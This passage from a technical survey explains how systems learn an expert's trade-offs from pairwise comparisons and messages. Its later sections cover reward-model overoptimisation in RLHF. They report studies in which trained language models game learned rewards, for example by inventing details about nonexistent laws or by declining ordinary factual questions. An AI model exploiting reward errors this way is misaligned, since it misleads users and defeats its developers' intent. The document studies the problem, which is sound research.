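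Giving correctness a larger fixed weight helped only partly. When correctness had half the total weight, accuracy after training was 45.9 per cent, still ten points below the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent by adjusting the weights during training, moving weight towards rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or have stopped improving. These adjustments are made to improve training and don't reflect anyone's values, so a developer who learned weights from an expert would have to keep the expert's weights separate from the changing ones. The method allows this because it can start from a fixed preference among the criteria and adjust around it.

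The fixed sum does not always reduce accuracy. It raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. On the Qwen model, two other training algorithms kept accuracy above 52 per cent with the same equal weights, so the drop was partly due to the algorithm. The fixed sum also did better on the plain average of correctness, format and length, which was 75.4 with fixed weights and 66.8 with adaptive ones. An expert who valued the three equally should therefore prefer the model trained with fixed weights. Hardly anyone would prefer it, which suggests that equal weights do not describe what people want from a mathematical answer.

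Yuan and colleagues leave code generation to future work, but runtime and memory have the same structure, because a program that skips the task is easy to write and does well on both. A developer who adds these rewards to a reward for correct output should therefore track correctness separately rather than rely on the total.

### Flexibility against the number of comparisons

A rule that can represent more trade-offs usually has more parameters to learn. The table gives the number of free parameters in three rules when the weights must add up to 1. The middle column is for a Choquet integral in which criteria interact only in pairs, the version that Angilella and colleagues use.

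| Criteria | Weighted sum | Choquet, pairs only | Choquet, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

Each comparison the expert answers at best halves the remaining possibilities, so placing each quantity in one of ten intervals takes about 3.3 error-free answers per quantity if all of them can vary freely. With ten criteria, that is about 30 answers for a weighted sum, 180 for a model with pairwise interactions and 3,400 for the full Choquet integral. A system needs fewer answers if it uses the constraints on a capacity, and more if the expert makes mistakes. Even so, a full Choquet integral over ten criteria requires more answers than one person could be asked to give.

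One option is to add only the interactions needed to fit the expert's answers. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) does this for options, such as smartphones, that either have or lack each of several features. In its example with four features, five numbers reproduce an expert's whole ranking, while a model with every interaction among up to three features needs 14. The method makes a prediction only if all the simplest models that fit the answers agree on it. Suppose the expert has ranked four features singly, from A (worst) to D (best). Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit her ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. A and D together are worth more than B and C under the first set of values (6 against 5) but less under the second (6 against 7), so the method makes no prediction. It therefore misses some guesses that would have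 been correct, but avoids wrong ones made without evidence.

A flexible rule can need fewer comparisons than its number of parameters suggests. With two criteria, each of the networks of Wang and colleagues has more than 1,200 connection weights, yet they were useful after a few dozen comparisons. Requiring that more of each criterion is better already excludes most of the functions such a network could otherwise represent. The system also only has to find a good program, so it does not need to learn the expert's trade-offs in regions where there are no good programs.

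Well-chosen comparisons also make it possible to find out with fewer answers whether the simple rule is wrong. Suppose the programmer has the Choquet utility in the first table and her choices have logistic noise with a scale of 0.1. She prefers C to B by only 0.02, so she picks C 55 per cent of the time, and the system would need about 270 answers to be 95 per cent sure that the majority is right. Delivering B instead of C would also matter little, since it would lower her utility by only 0.02.

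The answer is clearer with more lopsided programs. Suppose one takes 1 second and 900 megabytes, and another takes 9 seconds and 100 megabytes. Under any weighted sum, their scores add up to 1 and C scores 0.5, so at least one of them is as good as C. Under her Choquet utility, both score 0.34, and she picks C over each of them about 83 per cent of the time. Five answers to each question are then enough for the same confidence that the majority is right. A system can therefore start with a weighted sum, ask the expert a few such questions early on, and add interactions only if she keeps choosing the balanced program.

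## How to choose questions and trials when the utility is still being learned

Suppose the system has narrowed the programmer's weight on runtime to two equally likely values, 0.4 and 0.6. It can now ask her another question, which takes some of her time, or write and test another program, which takes computation. Her answers improve its estimate of her utility, and the trials show which combinations of runtime and memory are achievable.

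The learned utility only has to be accurate near the best achievable programs. The system needs to know whether A or B is better, which depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.4, B is worth 0.66 and A 0.48, but at 0.6, B falls to 0.54 and A rises to 0.62. The system doesn't need to work out what D is worth to her, because C dominates D.

When trials are slow or expensive, they are commonly chosen by Bayesian optimisation. The system fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. A formula called an acquisition function then scores each candidate for the next trial, favouring those whose predicted results are good or still uncertain. In the standard version, each trial returns the number to be maximised. A trial of a program instead returns its runtime and memory use, and the system still has to learn how the expert values them.

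### Alternating between questions and trials

Lin and colleagues' method, Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration, uses two Gaussian processes. The first, $f$, predicts the outcomes of a design. For a program, the design might be its cache size and number of threads, and the outcomes its runtime and memory use. The second, $g$, predicts the utility of those outcomes to the expert, and is fitted to her comparisons using the probit model.

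The system first tests a batch of designs spread across the space and fits $f$ to the results. The expert then compares a series of pairs of outcomes, and the system updates $g$ after each answer without running any trials. Next, the system uses both models to choose a new batch of designs, tests them in parallel and updates $f$. Blocks of questions and batches of trials alternate until the budget runs out. At the end, the expert sees the outcomes of every design tested and picks a design herself.

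To choose a batch $x_1, \dots, x_q$, the system looks for the largest expected improvement on the designs $X_n$ that it has already tested:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\; \max_{i \le q} g(f(x_i)) - \max_{x \in X_n} g(f(x))\Big\}\Big].$$

The average covers the uncertainty in both models. Suppose the system has tested B and C, and a new design is sure to have A's runtime and memory. At a weight of 0.4, A is no better than the best design already tested. At 0.6 it is 0.08 better than B, so the expected improvement is 0.04. The design is therefore worth a trial, although A's average utility of 0.55 is lower than B's 0.60.

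Because the two models are separate, the system can ask about outcomes that no trial has produced, such as whether the expert prefers 2 seconds and 600 megabytes or 4 seconds and 300 megabytes. But it should ask only about outcomes that some design could achieve. One of the four programs takes 1 second and another uses 100 megabytes, but there may be no program that does both. If there isn't, the expert's opinion of such a program would hardly help to choose between A and B.

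Early in the search, it is unclear which outcomes are achievable. Lin and colleagues therefore draw one plausible outcome function at random from $f$ before each question and pick the pair to compare from the outcomes that function can produce. As trials accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the questions concentrate on outcomes that real designs can produce. In simulations, this generally worked better than picking questions from a box around all the outcomes, even though the box had nearly exact limits, which a real expert would be unlikely to know.

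### The expected utility of the best option

The system still needs a rule for choosing the pair. Lin and colleagues propose the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g(y_1), g(y_2)\}\big].$$

For each pair of options, the system calculates the value of whichever option is better under each plausible utility, then averages these values. It asks the expert about the pair with the highest average. This calculation is short for the three programs on the Pareto front.

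| Pair | Better option's utility at $w = 0.4$ | Better option's utility at $w = 0.6$ | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| B and C | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The system should therefore ask about A and B. If the model of utility is Gaussian, EUBO has a simple formula. With estimated utilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and a standard deviation $s$ for the difference between the two utilities,

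$$\mathrm{EUBO} = \mu_1 \Phi(\delta) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\delta) + s\,\phi(\delta), \qquad \delta = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A pair scores well if both options look good and the system is unsure which is better. With equal estimates and $s = 0.3$, the uncertainty adds 0.12 to the score.

EUBO is a proxy for the value of information, which is harder to compute. The value of information is how much the expert's answer would raise the expected utility of the program the system delivers. Without asking, the system would deliver B, for an average of 0.60. An error-free comparison of A and B would let it deliver the better one, for an average of 0.64, so the question is worth 0.04. Comparing B and C is worth nothing, since she would choose B at either weight. Comparing A and C is also worth 0.04. She would choose C at a weight of 0.4 and A at 0.6, so her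 answer would reveal the weight, and the system could deliver B at 0.4 and A at 0.6.

EUBO therefore does not rank all the questions by their value, since it puts the question about A and C last. But Lin and colleagues prove that if answers are error-free, and under mild continuity conditions, any pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. This is because after any question, the system will deliver one program if the expert answers one way and possibly a different program if she answers the other way. It would do at least as well to ask her about those two programs directly and deliver the one she prefers. For instance, after a question about A and C, the system delivers B or A, so it would do at least as well to ask about A and B.

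For noisy answers, Lin and colleagues prove a weaker result. Under the probit model with noise $\sigma$, the pair with the highest EUBO is worth at least

$$V_0 - 0.43\,\sigma,$$

where $V_0$ is the value of the best question if answers were error-free. In the example, $V_0$ is 0.04. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the bound is slightly below zero, so it guarantees nothing, because a question can never have a negative value if the system is free to ignore the answer. The bound is useful only when the expert's errors are small compared with what she could gain.

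### Allowing for an error in the next answer

Noise in the answers can considerably change the value of a question. Suppose the programmer's answers follow the logistic model with a noise scale of 0.1. If she compares A and B, the system delivers whichever she picks, for an average utility of 0.615. The question is now worth 0.015 instead of 0.04. Comparing A and C is worth nothing, because the two are almost equal at a weight of 0.4 and she would often pick A by mistake, so the system would do better to deliver B even after she picks A. EUBO ignores this noise but still selects the right question here.

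The knowledge gradient is the expected gain in utility from one more observation. Computing it for a Gaussian process seemed to require approximation, because the distribution of utilities is no longer normal after a comparison. Wu and Gardner (2026) found an exact formula in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. They noticed that under the probit model, the expert picks $x_1$ exactly when the utility difference plus a normal error is positive, and the mean of a normal variable under such a condition is a textbook result.

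Let $\Delta = g(x_1) - g(x_2)$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and measure utility in units in which the error has standard deviation 1. After the answer "$x_1$ over $x_2$", the estimated utility of any option $x$ rises from $\mu(x)$ to

$$\mu(x) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[g(x), \Delta]}{\sqrt{v+1}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v+1}},$$

or falls if the covariance is negative. The system finds the best option after each possible answer and weights the two results by how likely the answers are. The step from one answer to the next is exact, but it starts from a Gaussian approximation to everything the system has learned so far.

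Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six standard functions with two to seven inputs, modelling utility directly over designs without a separate model of outcomes. Each run had 100 comparisons after some initial questions. They set the noise so that the simulated expert made errors in 10 or 30 per cent of comparisons among the best 1 per cent of designs. At the lower noise level, the exact rule beat EUBO and the other alternatives on five of the six functions, and it was also competitive at the higher level. An acquisition function built for numerical feedback was competitive too, even though they did not adapt it to comparisons. The choice of acquisition function may therefore matter less than the theory suggests.

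The exact calculation helps only if the assumed noise is about right. On the two-dimensional Levy function, the exact rule did slightly worse than EUBO when the expert made no errors. After 50 questions, its best guess was 0.0191 below the maximum and EUBO's was 0.0182 below. The exact rule assumed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so it underestimated how much an answer would raise the winner's estimate, especially for similar options. Suppose two options look equally good and have the same variance. If the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 1, an error-free answer raises the winner's estimate by 0.40, but the rule predicts 0.28. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the true rise is 0.040, but the rule predicts 0.004. The rule therefore avoided close comparisons around the maximum, where most of EUBO's questions fell.

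### One block of questions or several

Lin and colleagues compared whole searches in simulation. Their main test problems included a car's crash safety, with three outcomes, and the design of a car cab, with nine. The hidden utilities ranged from weighted sums to the distance from a chosen point on the Pareto front. The simulated expert answered 25 questions after each of three rounds of trials and picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference between the two options.

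The comparison included a search for the whole Pareto front, a search with randomly chosen trials, and a search that was given the true utility. It also included preferential Bayesian optimisation, which models the expert's utility directly as a function of the design and asks her only about designs it has tested. The two versions of EUBO that took account of what was achievable consistently came closest to the search with the true utility. They also did better than the search for the whole Pareto front. Results were similar when the expert's errors followed the more realistic probit model.

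Interrupting an expert three times can be more trouble than asking her 75 questions at once, so Lin and colleagues repeated the test with all 75 questions asked after the first round of trials. The final results did not differ significantly for the methods that model outcomes and utility separately. Preferential Bayesian optimisation did much worse with a single block of questions than with several.

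This is probably because a model of outcomes and a model of utility can each improve without the other. If the expert has said how she trades runtime against memory, the system can score a program it tests later from its runtime and memory alone. If the system has learned only which cache sizes she likes, it has to guess her opinion of a new setting from its similarity to old ones, and measuring the new setting's runtime and memory doesn't help until she compares it with another.

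The result depends on the utility staying fixed. The simulated expert's trade-offs did not change between rounds, so nothing could be lost by asking early. If seeing better programs changes what the programmer wants, a single early block of questions would record preferences she no longer has by the end. Even with a fixed utility, the first trials (16 or 32 in these tests) have to be varied enough to suggest which outcomes are achievable.

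### Messages in place of comparisons

An expert can often convey more in a sentence than by comparing two designs. LILO, the system of Kobalczyk and colleagues, lets her answer questions in her own words while keeping the numerical search. In each round, a language model writes the questions and, after she answers, uses all her messages so far to predict which design she would prefer in pairs of tested designs. LILO fits a Gaussian process to these predicted comparisons to learn a utility over designs, then uses a standard acquisition function to choose the next batch.

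One of the test tasks is to choose a neural network design from 15,625 possibilities. A trial returns a network's accuracy, training time, size and latency (how long it takes to produce an answer). Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated two experts. "Research" cares mostly about accuracy, and "Edge", who wants to run the network on a small device, cares mostly about low latency and small size.

Suppose the Edge expert writes that anything slower than 20 milliseconds is useless to her. Two rounds of six trials produce 12 networks, which make 66 pairs. If four networks are fast enough, the message alone settles the 32 pairs in which one network meets the limit and the other does not. A comparison settles one pair, plus whatever the system can infer from similar designs. As new results come in, the language model can also apply the message to networks that the expert has never seen.

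Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO for eight rounds in ten environments, each combining a set of outcomes with a hidden utility. LILO generally found good designs sooner than searches that received two error-free comparisons, or even two true utility values, per round. With one message per round, it could outperform searches that received 8 to 16 comparisons or utility values. Its advantage was greatest in the earliest rounds and shrank as the search went on, especially in longer runs. This would be expected if messages mostly convey general requirements. Once every promising network meets the 20-millisecond limit, that limit no longer helps choose between them, and directly comparing two good networks is more informative.

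Language models that proposed designs themselves, without the Gaussian process, sometimes started well but then improved little. LILO also did better when the language model compared designs than when it scored each one, much as people are more reliable when they compare. In another test, where the outcomes were written summaries of news articles instead of numbers, LILO matched the best searches that used comparisons or true utility values, because it needs a language model that can read the outcomes but no numerical model of them.

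The figure of 8 to 16 comparisons probably overstates the value of a real expert's message. In every environment, a language model played the expert, and Kobalczyk and colleagues gave it a description of the hidden utility in words. It could therefore state that utility directly, which a real expert often cannot do. In the main tests, the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, also interpreted the messages, so they were unusually likely to be interpreted correctly. On the other hand, the rival searches received error-free answers, which no person could give. The figure also doesn't account for effort, and writing a thoughtful reply takes longer than clicking on a preferred option.

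### How fast the mistakes can shrink

Simulations cover only the utilities that someone chose to test. Theorists instead try to bound a search's regret, the total shortfall of the options it asked about compared with the best one, for every utility of a given kind. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, define the regret after $T$ questions as

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(x^* \succ x_t) + P(x^* \succ x_t') - 1}{2},$$

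where $x^*$ is the best option and $x_t$ and $x_t'$ are the two options in question $t$.

For a programmer with a weight of 0.5 and logistic noise of 0.1, B is the best of the four programs. She picks it over A 62 per cent of the time and over C 73 per cent. A question about A and C therefore adds 0.18 to the regret, and a question about A and B adds 0.06. Comparing B with itself would add no regret but would provide no information. To keep total regret low, a system has to explore early and then concentrate on good options.

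This measure suits a restaurant recommender, whose user has to eat at both places before comparing them. It suits programming less well, because the programmer mostly cares about the final program. Kayal and colleagues also bound the number of questions needed to find a nearly best option. For very smooth utilities, getting twice as close to the best option takes about four times as many questions.

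Their main result concerns how much the system loses by seeing only comparisons instead of numerical scores. When the expert gives each option a noisy score, the best methods have a regret of order

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T},$$

where $\Gamma(T)$ measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the utility. It grows very slowly for smooth utilities and faster for rough ones. In 2024, Xu and colleagues had proved a bound of order $(\Gamma(T)\,T)^{3/4}$ for comparisons. If $\Gamma(T)$ hardly grows, that bound requires 16 times as many questions to halve the average regret, while four times as many are enough with scores. Kayal and colleagues proved that comparisons can achieve the same order as scores, apart from logarithmic factors.

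Asking an expert which of two options is better can be nearly as informative as asking her to score both, as long as the options are close in utility. Suppose they are equally good and her scores have the kind of noise that leads to the logistic model. Knowing only which score is higher then gives three quarters as much information about the difference in utility as knowing the difference between the two scores. If the options are three noise scales apart, the share falls to about 14 per cent, because she nearly always picks the better one and her choice reveals little about how much better it is.

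Kayal and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact. It works in rounds of increasing length. In each round, it asks about the pairs whose comparison is most uncertain, then discards every option unlikely to be the best. After the first round, the remaining options are close enough in utility for the answers to stay informative. An earlier bound, by Pásztor and colleagues, included a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is 4 if all options are equally good but exceeds 22,000 if utilities can differ by ten noise scales. Kayal and colleagues' bound avoids this factor once $T$ is large enough.

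These results assume that the answers follow the logistic model exactly, that the utility is fixed, and that the system is given the right kernel and a limit on how complicated the utility is. Kayal and colleagues call the match with the known limits for numerical scores informal, because those limits assume a different kind of noise.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, drop the requirement of a kernel and allow almost any class of utilities, as long as the true one belongs to it. Their algorithm picks the pair with the highest value of

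$$\hat U(x) + \hat U(x') + \omega(x, x'),$$

where $\omega$ is the most that any two utilities compatible with the answers disagree about the difference between $x$ and $x'$. With possible weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and an estimate of 0.5, A and B score 1.41, B and C 1.22, and A and C 1.19. In this example, the algorithm asks the same question as EUBO.

For utilities that are weighted sums of $d$ features, the regret is at most of order

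$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3,$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The part that grows with $T$ matches a proven lower limit, so no algorithm can do much better in the long run. But the long run may be very long. With three features and $\kappa$ at 22,000, and ignoring the constants, the fixed term is larger until about 40 billion comparisons. This is a weakness of the guarantee more than of the algorithm, which had lower regret than its main rivals in simulations with 2,000 questions. For utilities defined by a kernel, the bound works out at about $\Gamma(T)\sqrt{T}$, which is looser than that of Kayal and colleagues.

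In *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) assume only that similar designs have similar utilities. Their algorithm divides the space into regions and compares designs from each region with the same reference design. Without a common reference, a region could look good just because its designs had been compared with poor ones. The algorithm discards poor regions, subdivides the others and picks a better reference for the next round.

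The regret depends on the zooming dimension $z$, which measures how quickly the number of regions needed to cover the near-optimal designs grows as the regions shrink. The table compares the best of these regret bounds with those for numerical scores, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the utility | Regret with comparisons | Regret with numerical scores |
|---|---|---|
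| Weighted sum of $d$ features | $d\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Known kernel | $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$ | $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$ |
| Similar designs have similar utilities | $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$ | $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$ |

Sharma and colleagues also prove that the rate in the last row is the best possible for comparisons, if the chance of picking an option rises linearly with its advantage. Any comparison algorithm can be run with scores by scoring both options and naming the higher one the winner. An algorithm that needed fewer comparisons than this rate allows would therefore break the known limit for scores. The method requires $z$ in advance, which is rarely available in a real system.

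Equal rates do not mean that a few dozen answers are enough. Sharma and colleagues ran their main experiment for 100 million comparisons, which would take an expert more than three years at one per second without a break. The theory is good evidence that comparisons are not a fundamentally poor source of information, but it gives little guidance on how to use the 75 questions that a real expert might answer.

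### When the expert is unavailable

When the expert cannot answer questions during the search, the system has to learn from records of her earlier work. It can treat her past choices and edits as comparisons and fit a utility to them, much as Mittal and colleagues did with programmers' choices.

The system cannot choose what the records contain, and many past choices reveal little. With logistic noise of 0.1, a record of the programmer picking B over A multiplies the odds that the weight is 0.4 rather than 0.6 by about 2.8. A record of her picking C over D multiplies those odds by only 1.05, because she would nearly always pick C at either weight. About 22 such records are needed to equal one choice of B over A. A large archive of mostly easy decisions can therefore leave the system as uncertain as a short conversation would.

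Records can also omit the alternatives. If a log shows only that she used C, she may have preferred it to B or may never have seen a program like B. If a system assumed she had rejected every other program it can now write, it would learn a preference she never expressed. It is safer to use only choices where the rejected option was recorded, even if that means discarding most of the archive.

An expert who will be away can also leave a note. Kobalczyk and colleagues gave LILO a single message before the search began, which named a promising design, gave a range of good settings or explained what the variables meant. These messages led to much better designs at the start and better results overall. But the researchers took the promising designs and ranges from the best 10 per cent of 5,000 random candidates, which guaranteed that this advice was good. Advice from an old project might lead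 the search to the wrong region.

The system can keep running trials while the expert is away, since the formula for expected improvement averages over the utilities that fit her past choices. It can also put off the final decision until she returns and let her choose between two programs. EUBO is the average utility she would get by picking the better one. If weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are still equally likely, delivering B alone gives her an average utility of 0.60, while letting her choose between A and B gives her 0.64 if she chooses correctly.

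## What happens when optimisation exploits errors in the learned utility

While the programmer is away, the system keeps searching with the utility it has learned so far. Suppose her true weight on time is 0.5 and the system, after a few dozen noisy answers, has estimated it at 0.6. This small error is enough for the learned utility to rank A above B, although she would prefer B.

The search then finds a new program that takes 0.2 seconds and uses 910 megabytes, so its local utilities are 0.98 and 0.09. Moving from A to this program raises the learned utility from 0.620 to 0.624 but lowers the true utility from 0.550 to 0.535. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the learned utility keeps rising while the true utility stalls or falls.

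With the learned weight of 0.6 on time, saving a second justifies using up to 150 more megabytes, but with the true weight of 0.5 it justifies only 100. The move from A uses about 138 more megabytes for each second saved. Any change that uses between 100 and 150 more megabytes per second saved raises the learned utility but lowers the true one, and a search that tries enough programs will find such changes.

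### Why a search finds the errors

The learned utility exceeds the true one by $0.1(u_1 - u_2)$, which is 0 for C, 0.07 for A and 0.089 for the new program. The learned utility therefore overrates fast, memory-hungry programs, which steers the search towards them.

Selection causes trouble even when the errors have no direction. A program with a very high learned utility probably owes some of it to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the true utility $U$ and an independent error $Z$ are both normally distributed. On average, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

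$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true utility and the error in the learned utility both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a program that scores 0.3 above average on the learned utility is only about 0.15 above average on the true one. Searching harder still helps, because the true utility rises at half the rate of the learned one. The true utility would fall only if the errors were larger or more one-sided among the highest-scoring programs.

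They often are, because the expert compared ordinary solutions and the search leaves those behind. Suppose she has compared only programs that check their input. A program that skips the check may be faster than any of them, and her answers contain no evidence about how much she would mind. This change in the kind of solution is called distribution shift. A Gaussian process would at least report more uncertainty about a program with unfamiliar measurements, but a single neural network returns one number for familiar and unfamiliar programs alike. (The short, wrong answers to mathematics problems had a different cause, the rule for adding the rewards.)

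### Training from human feedback

Developers use learned utilities on the largest scale when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The model writes pairs of responses, people say which they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to the answers, usually with the logistic response model. They then train the language model to write responses $x$ with a high value of

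$$\hat U(x) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to $x$ and $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability under the starting model. The second term penalises responses that the starting model would rarely write. Its average without the $\lambda$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in units called nats how far the model has moved. Generating 256 responses and keeping the one with the highest learned utility moves it by about 4.5 nats.

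The penalty is there because training can push a model into regions where the reward model's scores are high but the responses are no better (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026). With several criteria, the weights are another source of error. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) assumes that the weights are known, so in a real application a wrong weight, such as 0.6 instead of 0.5, would add to any errors from the reward models.

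*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach works with neural networks. People compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and new comparisons kept arriving while the reward model and the player trained side by side. In a variant with simulated answers, where the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long volleys.

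Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically five years later. Human answers were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true utility. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. When they picked the best of $n$ responses by a small model's score, the true gain followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{divergence}},$$

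where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. This gain rises to a peak, and is back to zero at four times the divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak.

### A small training error can allow a large loss

Gans gives an example simple enough to work out the rise and fall by hand. A model has three possible outputs, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. The learned scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output scores highest because it has some superficial feature that raises its score.

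The learned score ranks the better output higher in 92 per cent of random pairs of different outputs from this model. The table shows the results of training on that score with weaker and weaker penalties.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of the worst output | Average learned score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
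| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Moderate training improves the result by replacing the second output with the first. Hard training then replaces the first with the third, so the user gets the worst output every time. The learned score rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general results about this gap between training error and regret. Regret here means only how far the behaviour finally chosen falls short of the best. They measured training error as the average difference between learned and true reward over the training data. If the set of possible situations and actions is fixed and the data cover all of them, a low enough error guarantees low regret. The case of choosing from a list of programs shows why. Suppose the average error is $\epsilon$ and the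 rarest program makes up a share $m$ of the data. Then the errors on the program the search picks and on the truly best program add up to at most $\epsilon/m$, so the expert can lose no more than that.

This guarantee is of little use if there are many possible programs. With a million equally common ones, the average error has to be below one ten-millionth to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed average error $\epsilon$, some data distributions allow high regret. A distribution does so if some bad way of behaving involves only situations and actions that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. A learned reward can be completely wrong about all of these and still have an average error below $\epsilon$. If it overrates them enough, optimisation will choose the bad behaviour. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice.

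They showed that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Switching entirely to an output that the starting model produces once in a million times incurs a penalty of about $14\lambda$ under the formula above. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty is too small to prevent that switch once the learned utility rates the output about 0.14 above the alternatives. An error of a whole point on that output would add only a millionth of a point to the average error over the starting model's outputs.

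### What later experiments found

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Overoptimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true utility.

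How far a system can safely go depends on how many comparisons it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Moving the model by $K$ nats is roughly like choosing among $e^K$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they say nothing about any others. Choosing among many more than that adds risk without adding information.

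The number of candidate responses should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Increasing both a hundredfold, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the upper limit on the gain by only about a quarter.

The model is crude, because the point of a reward model is to judge responses that nobody has compared. Even so, the predicted growth with $M$ fitted experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the highest true gain each could produce. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or to its square root. For the smallest reward model, they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explain 99.2 and 99.0 per cent of the variation respectively.

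In other recent experiments, the true utility levelled off without falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to two billion parameters and compared the learned reward with the average score from two larger reward models. By the end, the larger models' scores had stopped rising, and between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in those scores. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, and the scores did fall slightly in a run with a weaker penalty. Gao and colleagues had mostly trained without this penalty, which may explain why their curves fell.

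Wang and colleagues also looked at which errors the training exploited. They used two reward models that were equally accurate on new comparisons, at about 80 per cent, but led to opposite faults. Neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and language models trained on it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in at least 97 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The other favoured answers that looked diligent, and models trained on it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

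Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion. The frequency of these answers hardly changed during training, probably because neither model gave them extra reward. Optimisation amplifies faults that raise the learned utility, but it can leave faults that are simply not penalised at their original level.

Even an accurate measure of average quality can miss the exploitation of errors in a learned utility. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated robots whose success at the task rose during training while one kind of failure became more common.

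### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

The obvious response to distribution shift is to ask the expert about the new solutions. The most useful comparison is between a new solution and a good one of a different kind. In the programming example, the system could ask the programmer to choose between the 0.2-second program and B. With logistic noise of 0.1, she picks B about 66 per cent of the time, while a weight of 0.6 predicts only 30 per cent. Each choice of B therefore more than doubles the odds that the weight is 0.5 rather than 0.6. Comparing the new program with A would be much less useful, because the two are so similar that choosing A multiplies those odds by only 1.1.

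Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated checks of this sort on language models. In each of four rounds, the current model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them in place of people. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. The models they trained were small, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. They ran nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

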